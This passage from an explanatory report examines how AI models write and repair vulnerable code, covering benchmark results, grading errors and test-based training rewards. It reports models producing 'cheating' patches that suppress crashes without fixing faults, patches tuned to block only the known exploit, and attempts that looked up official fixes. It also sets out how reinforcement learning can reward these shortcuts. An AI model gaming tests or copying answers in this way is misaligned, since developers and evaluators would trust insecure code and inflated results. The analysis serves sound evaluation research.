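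Some patches stopped the crash by removing or altering code without repairing the fault, which Meta calls "cheating". This happened more often when the model retried within the same conversation. The comparison caught most of these.

To see how far the comparison could be trusted, security experts reviewed 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing:

| | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected |
|---|---|---|
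| **Experts accepted** | 5 | 0 |
| **Experts rejected** | 7 | 32 |

The experts rejected 39 of the 44 patches, so an overly strict comparison does not explain the low success rates. The comparison was too lenient, because 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong. It accepted all five correct patches, but that is a small sample. A method that wrongly rejected a third of correct patches would still accept all five 13% of the time.

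Meta's method requires an official fix, so it works for a benchmark but not for a new vulnerability, which has no official fix yet. *DeepDiff* therefore uses the original vulnerable program as the standard for comparison.

The paper's example comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. One function converts a name into a number and uses that number as a position in a table, without checking that the table is long enough. The maintainers added the missing check. A faulty patch also added a check, but it reversed the test for whether the conversion had succeeded, so it rejected every valid name, including the one in the exploit. This patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. But the patched program no longer creates a file when given an ordinary valid name, as the original does.

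The evaluation used 385 patches, all of which stopped the original crash. Of these, 251 were wrong and 134 were the developers' fixes or equivalent to them. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking for crashes or failed builds exposed 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing their behaviour with the original program's exposed 64%, but also wrongly flagged 18% of the correct patches.

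Suppose 20 out of 100 patches are wrong. At these rates, the comparison would flag about 13 wrong patches and about 14 correct ones, so roughly half the alarms would be false. That may be acceptable, since each alarm comes with an input that the developer can try. The rate for patches by real agents could be quite different, because the researchers made the wrong patches by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a condition or changing a limit by one.

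Some false alarms arise because maintainers change harmless behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC case, the program freed a block of memory when an operation succeeded and then tried to use it. The official fix frees the memory only when the operation fails and then returns an error, whereas the old program ignored such failures and carried on. *DeepDiff* flags this difference, although the maintainers intended it. Requiring a specific description of the visible change before raising an alarm lowered false alarms to 13%, but it also missed slightly more wrong patches.

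Comparing a patched program with the original can also miss errors like the one in the `range()` patch. As far as the simplified code shows, that patch changes only calls that used to crash. *DeepDiff* compares only harmless inputs, so it would skip those calls. Comparing the patch with the maintainers' version could expose the error, as long as the inputs included a call such as `range(9.9, '0')`.

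### What experts found in the AI Cyber Challenge

Human review catches errors that automatic checks miss. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, so stopping the exploit and passing the tests was not enough.

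Researchers often report that 16% to 38% of patches in the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were wrong despite passing every automatic check. *PatchBench*, for example, gives this range. The range comes from *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) and combines two different measurements.

The 38% comes from a laboratory test after the competition. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 vulnerabilities from the final to Claude Code and to MultiRetrieval, a simple repair agent from Team Atlanta's winning system. Both used models of roughly the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. Automatic checks tested whether each patched program built, resisted the exploit and passed the functional tests, and two experts then reviewed each patch that passed. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%), so the upper end of the range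 should be 46%.

The 16% comes from the competition, where 83.8% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches counted as correct. Trail of Bits, which came second, had an accuracy of 79.2%. Both teams had tested their patches against several exploits before submitting them, which may explain part of their advantage. But duplicates and other problems could also lower a submission's score, so the 16% may not all be wrong fixes.

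The rejected patches also failed in different ways. Some broke the program. One patch for a library that unpacks archives converted relative links into absolute ones, when it only needed to check that they did not lead outside the target folder. A patch for an image library produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Other patches left part of the vulnerability open. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agents repaired the files named in the crash report but missed another copy of the code, which the program actually used. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many patches failed in each way, so their figures, like those from PVBench, do not show the rate of exploitable patches.

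### Could the maintainers' tests be too strict?

A sound patch can fail the maintainers' tests just because it behaves differently from the maintainers' own patch. Many tests in PVBench require exact output. One test for libxml2, a library that reads XML files, requires a particular error message about a circular definition. A patch that rejected the same file with a differently worded message would fix the vulnerability but fail the test. *PatchEval-Verified* loosened some of its tests for this reason.

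A correct patch can also fail because of the test setup. Le and colleagues describe a case in Fiber, a Go web framework, where the agent repaired the vulnerability and improved an existing test. The maintainers had changed the same test in their fix. Their version conflicted with the agent's when the evaluation software tried to add it, so the software recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

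*Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a way to measure such mistakes that takes little work. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, so if one of these copies is recorded as failing, something is probably wrong with the evaluation. This method would detect conflicts like the one in Fiber, but not tests that are too narrow, because an exact copy of the developers' fix passes even a test that accepts nothing else.

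It is harder to establish how often tests are too narrow. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for 500 ordinary programming tasks. Its researchers found that the new tests for 53 tasks (11%) depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. This does not mean that 11% of correct patches would have failed, and the tests were not ones that maintainers had written with a fix.

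Yu and colleagues argue that the maintainers' tests are reliable because most of the patches that pass are equivalent to the official fix. But this shows only that bad patches seldom pass. The tests may also reject good patches, which would be among the 1,250 that failed. The researchers sorted all of those into three kinds of fault, with no category for a valid alternative. They counted a patch as having the wrong root cause if it changed a different function from the maintainers' fix, although some flaws can be repaired properly in more than one place.

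The failures were also concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. Among patches that passed the existing tests, all failed the maintainers' test for 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, and all passed it for 65. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that some vulnerabilities are much harder to repair than others, but tests that accept only one solution would produce the same pattern.

Even so, narrow tests are unlikely to account for most of the problem. If half of the 1,250 failed patches were valid alternatives, the other half plus the 172 patches that bypassed a check would still be 27% of the patches that had stopped the exploit and passed the existing tests. In Meta's much smaller sample, experts who could accept an unusual but correct repair still rejected most of the patches.

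The failure of the `range()` patch does not depend on the maintainers' preferences, because PHP's documentation requires the result that their test checks.

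## Do stronger models, better instructions or security tests close the gap?

Stronger models, better instructions and security tests do not close the gap. Newer models write more code that works and resists attack, but even the best write some code that works but is exploitable. Instructions can help or do harm, depending on the model and on whether the instructions are correct. Security tests usually help, but code that a model has revised until it passes them may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

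### Three generations of models

Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through three generations on CWEval, whose tasks need a security precaution that the prompt doesn't mention. They measured the gap between two rates:

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

The gap is therefore the share of all programs that pass the functional tests but fail a security test. The table shows how much the gap has changed since the first generation, in percentage points, for each company's flagship models with one attempt per task. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

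| Family | First and newest flagship | Second generation | Newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5* | −17.5* |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4* |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6* |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0* |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6* |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7* |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5* | −2.7 |

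Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study of GPT, Claude and Llama models on the same benchmark concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that models are getting safer too, because the share of programs that were both working and secure rose in every model family they tested.

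For Google, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap between these rates hardly changed, but the exploitable share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%. For OpenAI, that share fell from 38% to between 13% and 16%. To a developer who accepts code because it works, this measure matters more than the gap.

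Upgrading to the next model does not always narrow the gap. The newest OpenAI and Google flagships both have a wider gap than their predecessors, but these increases could be due to chance because the researchers tested each generation only against the first. Smaller, cheaper models had a significantly wider gap than the flagship in 8 of 22 comparisons and a narrower one in only one, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

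Greater ability can even introduce a flaw. One type of task involves searching a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Earlier models used a plain text search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. In simplified form:

```python
def found(pattern, text):
    return pattern in text                         # earlier models

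def found(pattern, text):
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None    # newest models
```

The second version can do more than the first and gives the same answer for an ordinary word. But an attacker can send the pattern `(a+)+$` with a text of thirty a's followed by an exclamation mark. Python then tries more than 500 million ways of dividing the a's into groups before it reports no match. A few such requests could keep a server busy.

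Newer models hardly improved on other flaws. Nearly all models in every generation left log injection open, and most did the same for HTTP response splitting, in which line breaks in a user's input let an attacker add headers to a web server's reply. Preventing either flaw takes only one extra step, removing the line breaks. GPT-5 did this for response splitting in more than half of its working programs, so a model can do it.

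Memory of CWEval's public tasks may account for some of the progress, but not for the flaws that remained or got worse.

Repairs have also improved, but only partly. When Le and colleagues tested the newest Claude model in their study, a third of its patches that stopped the crash still failed the maintainers' test.

### Right and wrong guidance about a vulnerability

A developer who asks for a patch usually says something about the cause of the vulnerability, and may be wrong. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which sells security products, tested how much this matters. They used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.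 Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. The researchers combined nine prompts, which differed in how complete and correct their information was, with three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking tool, and free exploration. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

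1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability and preserved the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

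According to the paper, 4.5% of the patches introduced new vulnerabilities, so about 49% left the known vulnerability exploitable without adding another. The post does not report how many of these would have passed the projects' functional tests.

More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a function that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input instead of switching to a restricted evaluator. That may stop the known exploit, but another input might still get through. Keith Hoodlet, one of the paper's authors, said about 17% remained after filtering out fragile patches, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. He described this as a share of the clean fixes, but it fits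 better as a share of all patches, since two thirds of 26% is about 17%.

Models fixed fewer vulnerabilities when they were given wrong guidance. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile review of the paper, quotes fix rates of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. 1Password's post, which the company revised in October, reports a smaller difference: 31% clean fixes when the models had only vetted information and 15% when the information was wrong. The two versions may count success differently, but the post does not explain the change. In both, a model given a confident but mistaken diagnosis tends to follow it. The overall rate of 26.0% therefore depends partly on how many misleading prompts the researchers included.

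### How far to trust the 1Password figures

The study's main weakness is that the two models graded their own and each other's patches. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. A mismatch doesn't always concern security, since the graders had five categories and could, for example, disagree about whether a harmless change in behaviour mattered.

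One of the grading errors can be measured. The first official fix for Copy Fail, the Linux vulnerability, contained an off-by-one error (a position or length that is wrong by one). The maintainers corrected it in the next commit, but the graders had only the first version as their model answer. Of the 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that introduced a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. In Chrome, roughly 40% of the patches that used the right design moved the flaw to another function instead of removing it, and the graders accepted many of those as clean.

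These errors make the models look better than they were, a point that flyingpenguin's charge of disinformation tends to obscure. But graders who treat one official fix as the answer can also reject a sound alternative, and nobody has published a corrected total. The study covers only six vulnerabilities, all chosen because they were hard to fix, so even a perfectly graded average would be weak evidence about ordinary repairs. It also has no human baseline, although people make such mistakes too, as the Linux maintainers did in their first fix.

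*FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the paper for claiming that there was very little earlier work and for omitting directly relevant studies such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. It also cites a post in which Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading. Trail of Bits has its own interest here, because the paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet.

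1Password now acknowledges that the constraints in its study, including default tool settings and cost limits, may have limited the models' performance. Each attempt cost two to three dollars on average, including validation. A team repairing a serious Linux flaw could spend far more, so the study is better evidence about quick, cheap patches than about the best these models can do.

### Security reminders and secure-coding rules

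A general reminder to write secure code is the easiest instruction to add, but its effect is unpredictable. Liang and colleagues added one to nine Python tasks from CWEval and collected five programs per task. The number of programs that passed all the hidden functional and security tests rose from 13 to 20 out of 45 with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but fell from 10 to 5 with Qwen3-32B. Nine tasks are too few to establish either effect, but the results make it doubtful that a reminder always helps. The agents in the SusVibes evaluation also had a general reminder, and most of their working solutions were still vulnerable.

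More detailed rules do not solve the problem, because models often know them already. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions based on two widely used catalogues of secure-coding rules, from OWASP and CERT. Models scored far above chance, and those that understood the rules better tended to write more secure code. However, models often failed to apply rules they had answered questions about correctly.

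Some programs comply with a security rule but remain exploitable. For example, the download function's path check would meet the requirement to resolve a path fully before opening the file even without `os.sep`, but omitting `os.sep` would expose a neighbouring folder. Patir and colleagues conclude that guidance needs to be specific to the dangerous operation. They also warn that researchers have usually tested prompting methods with static analysis, so some reported gains may reflect what the analyser can detect rather than better security.

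The code included in a request may influence a model more than advice does. In CWEval's Python tasks on loading YAML data, the prompt imports an unsafe loader. Most programs used it, and 80% of the working programs were exploitable. In the matching JavaScript tasks, where the loader is safe by default, no working programs were exploitable. Tasks on signed login tokens showed a similar pattern. Python's library does not read a token unless the program names the signature algorithm, and only 4% of working Python programs were exploitable, compared with 73% in Go. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to put safe functions in the model's context. But they infer the benefit from differences between tasks and languages, and did not test it by changing the prompts.

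Practical instructions can also help. In the study by Le and colleagues, telling agents how to build and test the code raised the success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). That would be about five of the study's 25 C and C++ bugs. The instructions contain no security knowledge, but they let an agent find out that a patch has failed.

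### Showing the model the security tests

A security test is more exact than a reminder because it contains an attack and the result that the program must avoid. Liang and colleagues compared programs that models wrote from a description alone with programs they wrote when they could also read the visible functional and security tests. The study used 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks and five models (four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). A program succeeded if it passed the hidden tests.

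Showing models the tests raised the success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 22.2% to 73.3% on CWEval. Functional tests alone helped all three models tested on CWEval, but less than the full set did.

In two of the nine combinations, scores were lower with the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on one benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 45.5% to 41.8% on another, where more of its programs worked but the share that passed the security tests dropped from 74.5% to 56.4%. A long list of tests may distract a small model. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, mainly because there were few tasks.

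The tests can also guide repairs. Of 465 programs that models wrote without seeing any tests, 252 failed at least one visible test. The researchers returned the failures to the model and allowed two revisions. One feedback format included the complete error output, and the other showed at most two failures at a time, with security failures first.

| Effect on the hidden tests | Complete output | Security failures first |
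|---|---|---|
| Program failed before and now passes everything | 83 | 80 |
| Program passed everything before and now fails | 3 | 0 |
| Program worked before and no longer does | 15 | 8 |

The last row shows lost functionality. A score that counts only programs that are both working and secure would miss this loss, because most of these programs were insecure to begin with and already counted as failures. In one path traversal task, the model kept revising its program until it resisted the hidden attacks, but the program could no longer delete files in subfolders.

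### What a pass is worth after tuning

Passing the visible tests is weaker evidence of security once a model has used them. The next table covers the same 465 attempts under each condition.

| How the model used the visible tests | Programs that passed them all | Of those, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Read them before writing | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| Revised after failures, complete output | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
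| Revised after failures, security first | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

The third row understates the problem because it includes 213 programs that passed at the first attempt. Of the 147 programs that passed only after the model had seen a failure, 37 (25%) failed a hidden test. The model may have tuned these programs to the visible tests. Alternatively, these tasks may have been harder, so any program written for them would be more likely to have a remaining flaw.

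One program, like the redirect function, had to check web addresses. It passed every visible test but failed hidden ones that used deeper subdomains, encoded characters and user names inside the address. In `https://example.com@other.org/`, for instance, `example.com` is only a user name, and the browser goes to `other.org`.

Showing models the visible tests first still helped, with 316 programs passing both the visible and the hidden tests, compared with 201 otherwise. But an evaluator needs attacks that the model hasn't seen to measure how secure those programs are. More revisions don't replace those attacks. In one set of 55 programs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all passed the visible tests, so the model received no feedback to revise from, but ten failed the hidden tests.

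### Test results as a training reward

A model that reads tests can tailor one program to pass them. If a developer uses test results to train the model, any mistake in the tests can affect every program the model writes later. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Tests are convenient for scoring because they need no human judge.

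If the reward is 1 whenever the known exploit fails and the functional tests pass, a patch that merely blocks that exploit earns as much as a real fix. A simple case shows what follows. Suppose a model chooses among a few kinds of patch, where kind i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, and R is the average reward over all attempts. In basic policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, the push towards each kind is:

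push towards i = pᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

Suppose the model writes a root-cause fix 30% of the time, a local check that blocks only the known exploit 40% of the time, and a patch that fails outright 30% of the time:

| Kind of patch | Probability | Push if only the known exploit counts | Push if a held-out exploit also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause fix | 0.3 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Local check | 0.4 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
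| Failed patch | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

With the known exploit alone, training favours the local check over the real fix because the model already writes it more often. The last column assumes that the held-out exploit defeats every local check. If it defeats fewer than half, training still makes local checks more common at first. Later, as real fixes become more frequent and the average reward rises, training makes local checks less common, provided that the evaluator keeps finding exploits that defeat some of them, since a local check that no test defeats keeps its full reward.

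This argument rests on an invented example, not a measurement of a trained model. The error rates it depends on are real, but they come from evaluations. In P2Patch's attack loop, an agent got past 41 of 101 patches that had blocked the first exploit. *ContraFix* (2026), which describes a repair system, reports 77 patches that passed SEC-bench's checks but were wrong on manual inspection. Training that rewarded passing those checks would have rewarded all 77. Of these, 44 were incomplete or blocked only the supplied exploit, and 33 broke the program's behaviour. One patch for the media toolkit gpac protected the function the exploit reached, while several related functions relied on the same unchecked assumption.

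Rewarding security alone would create a different shortcut, since a program that does nothing resists most attacks. Patir and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can fail to distinguish refusing a request from writing secure code. Rewarding only code that passes both functional and security tests removes that shortcut, but the reward still depends on what the tests cover.

Tests that are too strict would also be a problem in training. giovannigatti (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, found that five of the benchmark's security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting them raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points. Training on the original tests would have discouraged those fixes and rewarded patches that resembled the maintainers' own.

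Scoring only the finished code also doesn't show how the model produced it. 1Password's researchers had to read the record of each attempt to find the 400 in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix. If a training reward had depended only on the final patch, a copied fix would have received the full reward, and the model would have learned to search for a fix that doesn't exist when a vulnerability is new.
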